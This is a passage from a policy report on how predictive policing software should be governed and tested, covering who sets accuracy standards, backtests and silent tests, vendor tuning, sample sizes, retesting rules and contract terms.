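Meetings with residents are not enough by themselves. At the National Academies workshop, the criminologist Charlotte Gill said that most of the "community-oriented" policing programmes she and her colleagues reviewed had involved the community only passively or indirectly, for example by asking residents about their worries without letting them help choose the response. It can also be hard to tell who represents a neighbourhood. Gill would consult residents before the police buy a tool, and would ask whether it forecasts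 the crimes residents care about most. Residents can answer that without any statistics, and their answer should shape the standard.

Legislatures have the widest authority and can bind every police force at once. Only a legislature could properly impose the EU's ban on some forecasts about individuals. Legislatures are worse at choosing accuracy thresholds, which have to differ from crime to crime and change as new evidence comes in. It is more sensible for them to forbid certain uses, require a published test, and name the body that sets the thresholds.

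Courts are better at enforcing a standard than at writing one. They are the most independent of the candidates and can order a police force to stop using a tool, but they act only when somebody sues, usually after the harm is done. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, could bring a case against London's police because officers stopped him in the street after a false face match and, by his account, held him for 30 minutes. But someone who gets extra police visits because of a score may never learn that the score exists. American courts have also declined to set a numerical threshold for suspicion, so they are unlikely to set one for software.

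### How the work could be divided

The ratings below are judgements, and a particular council or regulator may do better or worse.

| Body | Expertise in testing | Independence from police and vendors | Democratic authority | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | High, for their own product | None | None | Can refuse to sell |
| Police chiefs | Varies, low in small forces | Low | Indirect | High within the force |
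| City councils and police boards | Low | Mixed | High, locally | High, through budgets and local rules |
| Ethics committees | Mixed | Fairly high, but they rely on the force for information | Low | Advice only |
| National regulators and laboratories | High | High, unless they also promote the tools | Indirect | Depends on the law |
| Legislatures | Low | High | Highest | High, but slow |
| Courts | Low, though they hear experts | Highest | Low | High, once somebody sues |

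No single body does well on every criterion. The most defensible arrangement would have a national tester, with no part in selling or promoting the tools, measure their accuracy and publish the results on a fixed timetable. A legislature would decide which uses to forbid and who sets the minimum for the rest. For patrol maps, an elected local body would decide whether the benefit is worth the price and the wasted visits, after the ethics committee had questioned the force in public. The police would choose the alert cut-off within an approved range and would have to return to the elected body to go outside it. Under that rule, the forces that wanted the old face-matching cut-off could still have argued for it, but only openly, before decision-makers who had the error rates for Black women in front of them.

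Local choice is easier to defend for tools that map crime than for tools that list people. If one town accepts 19 wasted patrols for each useful one and its neighbour accepts nine, residents can argue about it at the next election. But if the two towns set different levels of proof for putting a teenager on a list, the teenager's chance of a police visit depends on which town they live in. The people most likely to be flagged are also few, often young, and easily outvoted. The minimum accuracy for person-based tools should therefore be set nationally, with local bodies free to demand more.

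## How can a tool be tested before and after it is put to use?

Whoever sets the minimum standard, someone has to check whether a particular tool meets it in a particular town. Tests on old records are quick and cheap, but they don't account for what officers do with a forecast. Street trials do, but they are slow and rarely conclusive. A force can run the cheapest tests first and stop as soon as a tool fails one.

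| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose and pass mark | Whether the force has a use for the tool | How good the tool is |
| Backtest on local records | How the tool compares with simple methods over several years | Whether the vendor tuned it to those years |
| Silent test | How well it forecasts crimes that have not happened yet | What officers will do with the forecasts |
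| Pilot with a control group | Whether officers use the forecasts, and how they treat people | Small effects on crime |
| Recorded decision | Who accepted the tool, and on what evidence | Whether they were right |
| Regular retests | Whether the tool still beats the simple method | How it will perform after the next update |

### Writing down the purpose and the pass mark

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a step-by-step framework for American agencies, came from a task force that included police executives, technology developers, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people. An agency that follows it first states what problem the tool should solve, which data it will track, how long the evaluation will last and how large an improvement would justify the cost. For a patrol map, the agency might write that the software will choose 20 boxes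 for each evening shift, and that it will replace the list of last year's worst boxes if it captures at least 20% more robberies and its precision is above the break-even figure.

The force should describe its current practice just as carefully. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises documenting "business-as-usual" precisely before the AI is introduced. Otherwise, months after adopting the software, a force may no longer know where it used to send its patrol cars.

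Fixing the target in writing before testing also keeps people from changing it later. After the West Midlands team found the flaw in its Most Serious Violence tool, it broadened the definition of the crime, and precision rose. There may have been good reasons for the change, but if the target had been fixed in advance, the revised tool would have counted as a new one and needed a new test.

The US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024) is a checklist for police trials. Its contributors included an assistant chief of the Miami police, Palantir's head of AI and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union. Forces that use the checklist must state what officers will do differently once they have the tool. In Plainfield officers did nothing differently, so the city could have saved the price of the software. The College of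 Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* (2025) adds a check on capacity, because if a tool scores cases faster than before, a force needs enough staff to act on the scores.

### Testing on past crimes

Somebody other than the vendor should run the backtest. *Predictive Use of Artificial Intelligence in Policing*, a primer for police, warns that vendors' claims generally lack independent scientific testing, and that secret methods make such testing harder. But the local test that Wheeler recommends doesn't require seeing the code, because each vendor forecasts a year of crimes and the force scores the forecasts.

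Errors in locating addresses can change a test's result. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that Google's address-lookup service often placed crimes hundreds or thousands of feet from where other services did. A PredPol box is only 500 feet wide, so the reporters checked hundreds of addresses by hand. If the vendor and the tester locate the same address differently, a correct forecast can count as a miss. The tester should therefore use the same set of coordinates for every method.

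The records must also go back far enough. Plainfield's published crime reports start in late February 2018, the same time as the forecasts. Comparing PredPol with a list of the boxes that had the most crime the year before would require an earlier year of reports from the city.

### How a vendor could tune a tool to the test

A vendor who knows how the tester will score its forecasts can raise the score without improving the forecasts. In the Portland contest, Flaxman and colleagues had a computer try a very large number of settings for each crime and period. The winning settings followed no pattern. Some used 250-foot squares, others 800-by-450-foot rectangles, and the total area ranged from the smallest allowed to the largest. The rules allowed this, but no police force could redraw its patrol boxes for every crime and every week to suit a score.

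Smaller boxes can raise the PAI even when the forecast is no better, as the Portland results showed, but they tend to lower precision. Albors Zumel and colleagues feared that boxes smaller than theirs would produce even more false alarms. A vendor would therefore choose small boxes for a test based on PAI and large ones for a test based on precision. The tester can prevent this by setting the size, number and timing of the boxes to match what the force can patrol.

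A vendor can also make its software look better by comparing it with a weak baseline. After the contest, Flaxman and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary density map that used standard settings. The model scored higher in 18 of 20 categories, by an average of 0.16 on the PEI scale, where 1 is the best possible score. But the most complicated part of the model added only about 0.05. Much of the rest came from tuning the simple parts, which a police analyst could also do. If the vendor may tune its software on old records, the tester should tune the baseline on the same records.

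A vendor that submits many versions of a tool can pass a test by luck. Suppose a vendor submits ten versions that are no better than the baseline, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tester should accept one version and count every failed attempt.

A silent test prevents the vendor from tuning the tool to known outcomes, because the tester records the forecasts before the crimes happen. The vendor could still change the software during the test. The College of Policing tells forces to lock a tool before any real-world test and to develop improvements separately until the next round.

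### How many crimes a silent test needs

In Plainfield, PredPol's robbery and assault forecasts captured 20 of 139 crimes, or 14%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 21%, so the software's true capture rate could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

Suppose that a list of last year's worst boxes would capture 10%. The standard formula for the number of crimes needed to tell the two apart is:

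crimes needed = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two capture rates. The 7.85 reflects the conventional 5% chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good methods and 80% chance of detecting a real difference of p₁ − p₂. For capture rates of 14% and 10%, the formula gives about 1,030 crimes. Plainfield had about 171 a year, so the test would take about six years.

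That formula treats the two methods' results as unrelated, but in a silent test both methods forecast the same crimes and will often flag the same boxes. Only crimes that one method captures and the other misses help show which is better. The more the methods overlap, the less chance variation there is to hide a real difference. The table keeps the capture rates at 14% and 10% and changes only the overlap.

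| Share of crimes that both methods capture | Crimes needed | Time in Plainfield |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (as if the two were unrelated) | about 1,030 | 6 years |
| 5% | about 680 | 4 years |
| 8% | about 390 | 2 years and 3 months |
| 10% (the software captures everything the list does, and more) | about 190 | 1 year and 2 months |

These figures are optimistic. They treat each crime as a separate event, but one gang may commit five robberies in a week, so a real test would need more crimes. They also assume that the software captures 40% more crime than the list, when the evidence suggests that the gain over a good simple method is usually much smaller. If the software captured 11% of crimes and the list captured 10%, with 8% captured by both, the test would need about 3,900 crimes, which would take Plainfield 23 years.

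A small town therefore has to rely on its old records for most of the evidence. Six years of records contain about 1,000 robberies and aggravated assaults, and a tester can score the software against them in a day. The tester can then use the silent test to check whether the software does about as well on new crimes as on old ones. Plainfield would have about 85 of these crimes in six months. Software with a true capture rate of 14% would capture about 12 of them, and would capture five or fewer only about one time in 65. A result that low would be a good reason to doubt the backtest.

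### Pooling crimes across forces

A joint test in six towns like Plainfield would cover about 1,000 robberies and assaults in a year. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) recommended tests of this kind, in which a company proposes a trial and several police forces opt in.

A pooled result shows how the software does on average, so it might hide a town where the software does worse than the list, as a method that won in Brisbane did in Townsville. The pooled score would also be close to a large city's own score if 900 of the 1,000 crimes happened there. The tester should publish each force's score beside the total. If the software beats the list by a similar margin in all six towns, a seventh has good reason to expect the same.

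Police forces can pool test results only if they all run the same test. The Society of Evidence Based Policing's *Beyond Responsible AI* says that evaluations of police AI use different methods, measure the same outcomes differently and appear in formats that do not transfer easily. PoliceAI could solve this for England and Wales. Its planned laboratory will benchmark commercial products in a British policing context, according to Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing*.

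The committee would also let a federal agency skip the field test if another agency had tested the tool under the same policy and in substantially similar conditions. This would save small forces a lot of money, but it conflicts with the College of Policing's rule that every force must test on its own data. A force could reasonably rely on another's pilot, since pilots are expensive and mostly show how officers behave. It should still run its own backtest, because the results depend on local crime and the test costs little.

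### What a pilot can show

In a pilot, some officers act on the forecasts while a control group uses the simple list. NAIAC ranks pilot designs by how well they rule out other explanations. It ranks blind randomised trials highest, in which officers cannot tell whether their map came from the software or the alternative, as in Los Angeles. Ordinary randomised trials come second, followed by introducing the tool in different districts at different times, and then by comparing the change in crime with the change in a place that did not adopt the tool. A simple before-and-after comparison is weaker, and matching individual cases is the weakest.

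One of the checklist's examples shows why randomisation matters. Cases where Miami detectives had help from the city's real-time crime centre had 66% better odds of being solved than similar cases without it. The researchers adjusted for neighbourhood and type of crime, but detectives may have turned to the centre when they expected it to have useful video, and those cases would have been easier to solve anyway.

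The checklist lists small samples as a threat to all of these designs. The Philadelphia trial, for example, had at most a 25% chance of detecting a 60% cut in crime. A single force should therefore not adopt or reject a tool because crime rose or fell during its pilot. It can count how often officers went to the boxes, how long they stayed, and how many stops, searches, complaints and uses of force followed. Comparing these counts with the control group's would give a local estimate of the harm to include in the break-even calculation. The committee advises collecting as many such measures as possible, since each one adds little to the cost.

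The Policing Project, a research and reform group at New York University, warns in *Six Steps Policymakers Can Take Now for Safer and More Effective AI* that a pilot may itself burden people. A force that tries the software in one district puts the whole burden on that district. If it instead chooses at random which days officers across the city get the software's map, it spreads the burden and can better compare days with and without the map.

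In England and Wales, the College of Policing tells forces to try a tool with a few users first, without letting its output affect the public. Its *Impact evaluation* recommends a randomised trial once a force has decided to extend the tool's use. This order suits software that summarises documents. But a patrol map tried this way gets only a silent test, so the force would not see how officers treated people in the marked areas until it had committed itself to wider use. For crime forecasts, the Council on Criminal Justice's order is better, with a pilot first and then a formal decision to proceed or stop.

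The force should put that decision on record. The template in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix G* (2026) has lines for the tool's cost, its funding source and the approver's signature. For tools already in use, the Council's *Appendix I* (2026) includes the question "If this system were proposed today, would you approve it?" The agency then records whether it will continue, modify or discontinue the tool, who decided, and when it will next review the tool.

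### How the American proposals compare

| | Council on Criminal Justice | NAIAC | Policing Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written mainly for | Agencies choosing or running a tool | Teams designing a field test | State and local lawmakers |
| Compare the tool with | The best alternative use of the same resources | Police work without the tool | Not specified |
| Independent testing | Yes, for "substantial-risk" tools | Favoured, with researchers, police and vendors working together | Vendors must prove that a third party has evaluated the tool |
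| Publish | Validation results and regular performance reports | Test plans and results, even if the agency rejects the tool | Lists of tools in use, with their uses and outcomes |
| Retest | Every year for substantial-risk tools | At an interval the force chooses | Monitoring after purchase |
| Who pays for tests | The agency, from the tool's budget | Federal grants | State grants for work with universities |
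| Minimum accuracy | The agency decides | None given | None given |

The Council's framework is the most complete, and its advice to "compare to alternatives, not to nothing" would prevent most of the misleading claims about forecasting tools. But whether a tool is independently validated can depend on whether the agency classes it as a substantial risk. One test is whether the tool influences stops, searches or arrests. A police chief could avoid independent validation by saying that a map only guides patrols and is therefore low-risk. Since officers may treat a flagged street as suspicious, it is safer to class the map as a substantial risk until a pilot shows otherwise.

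The framework also leaves out spreadsheets, so a list of the boxes with the most crime last year would escape review even if it sent officers to the same streets as a forecasting tool. Excluding the list is reasonable for measuring accuracy, since it is the baseline, but a patrol does the same harm whichever method chose the street.

The committee gives the best advice on designing a trial but says little about managing a tool afterwards. Its main recommendations were for the White House budget office to change a 2024 memo, which the office replaced seven months later. The Policing Project gives the least detail on testing but explains most clearly why it rarely happens. Most local forces buy too little to influence a vendor and have nobody who can run a test, so the group wants statewide purchasing standards and help from universities.

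### Retesting, and a rule for withdrawal

The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) tells forces to set thresholds that trigger a human review, retesting, retraining and a return to the ethics committee. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026) calls for a new assessment after a major update, a new use or signs of worse performance. But it requires an agency to shut a tool down at once only if reviewers reclassify it as prohibited, for example because it undermines constitutional rights. Software that had become no better than a list could therefore stay in use after repeated reviews.

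A force could adopt a simpler rule and go back to the list whenever the software fails to beat it at a retest. The list is free, and people would still be protected because it directs patrols to places with a long record of crime.

After adoption, the software is harder to test because patrols prevent some of the crimes it forecasts. The force can deal with this by continuing the Los Angeles design. Officers get the list on half the days, chosen at random, and the tester scores the software on those days only. In Plainfield this would leave about 85 robberies and assaults a year. If the force withdrew the software whenever it captured five or fewer of them, it would wrongly drop a tool with a 14% capture rate about one year in 65. But it would detect a fall by half in the capture rate only 45% of the time. Over two years, with about 171 crimes and a limit of 14, it would detect that decline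 nearly four times in five, with about the same risk of dropping a sound tool.

Police forces cannot use randomised trials as freely when a forecast determines who gets protection, because withholding protection at random could leave a victim in danger. They can still count how many of the people the tool rated as low risk were later attacked, and compare that number with the one from the backtest.

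### Contracts, publication and payment

Police lose most of these options if the contract does not provide for them. The Federation of American Scientists analysed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3% addressed transparency and 2.4% fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts ran for a decade or more.

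The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) lists contract terms that would support the testing sequence. The agency would specify how accurate the tool must be and require the vendor to report every change. It would also require a new validation after each update. The agency could refuse an update that alters the risk, give auditors access, and end the contract if the tool performs badly. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), which works on public procurement, recommends a short first term, renewal that depends on performance, and a right to end the contract with 60 to 90 days' notice.

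The clause on updates matters because existing customers can end up with a completely different product. When SoundThinking took over Geolitica's customers, it moved them to its own product. A senior vice president told The Markup that the company had not bought the source code of Geolitica's forecasting model. A city's earlier tests of Geolitica would not have shown how well the replacement worked.

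Vendors may resist making promises about accuracy, and the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or end them. A vendor can fairly object to guaranteeing a capture rate of 14%, because a change in local crime could lower the rate through no fault of the software. It has less reason to refuse a contract that depends on the software beating the list, since the same change would affect both methods.

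The contract should also give the force a permanent copy of every forecast and require a log of patrols, because nobody can check a tool after it has been used without both sets of records. The Markup's reporters found PredPol's forecasts in an unsecured cloud storage account, and most police departments told them that patrol records did not exist or were not public.

Forces should publish the results whether the tool passes or fails. Even the Portland contest's leaderboard showed only the top three places in each category. The College of Policing asks forces to send it every evaluation, including failures, so that others can avoid repeating a mistake. Sharing evaluations this way helps other forces but not necessarily residents or courts. The Policing Project would also require police to tell defendants when AI played a part in their case and to disclose what is known about its validity.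 A driver stopped because of a forecast could then show the court how often such forecasts had been wrong. Forces could put last year's forecasts online with little risk, though publishing tomorrow's patrol map might help burglars.

The College suggests asking the supplier to pay for an independent evaluation, since a good result would help it sell to other forces. This can work if the force chooses the evaluator and the supplier cannot delay or edit the report. But a supplier has little reason to fund a test it expects its software to fail. A single force has little reason to pay either, because the software may prevent only a few crimes a year and every other force can use the results for free. National or state governments should therefore pay for the large shared tests, and each force should pay for the much cheaper check on its own records.
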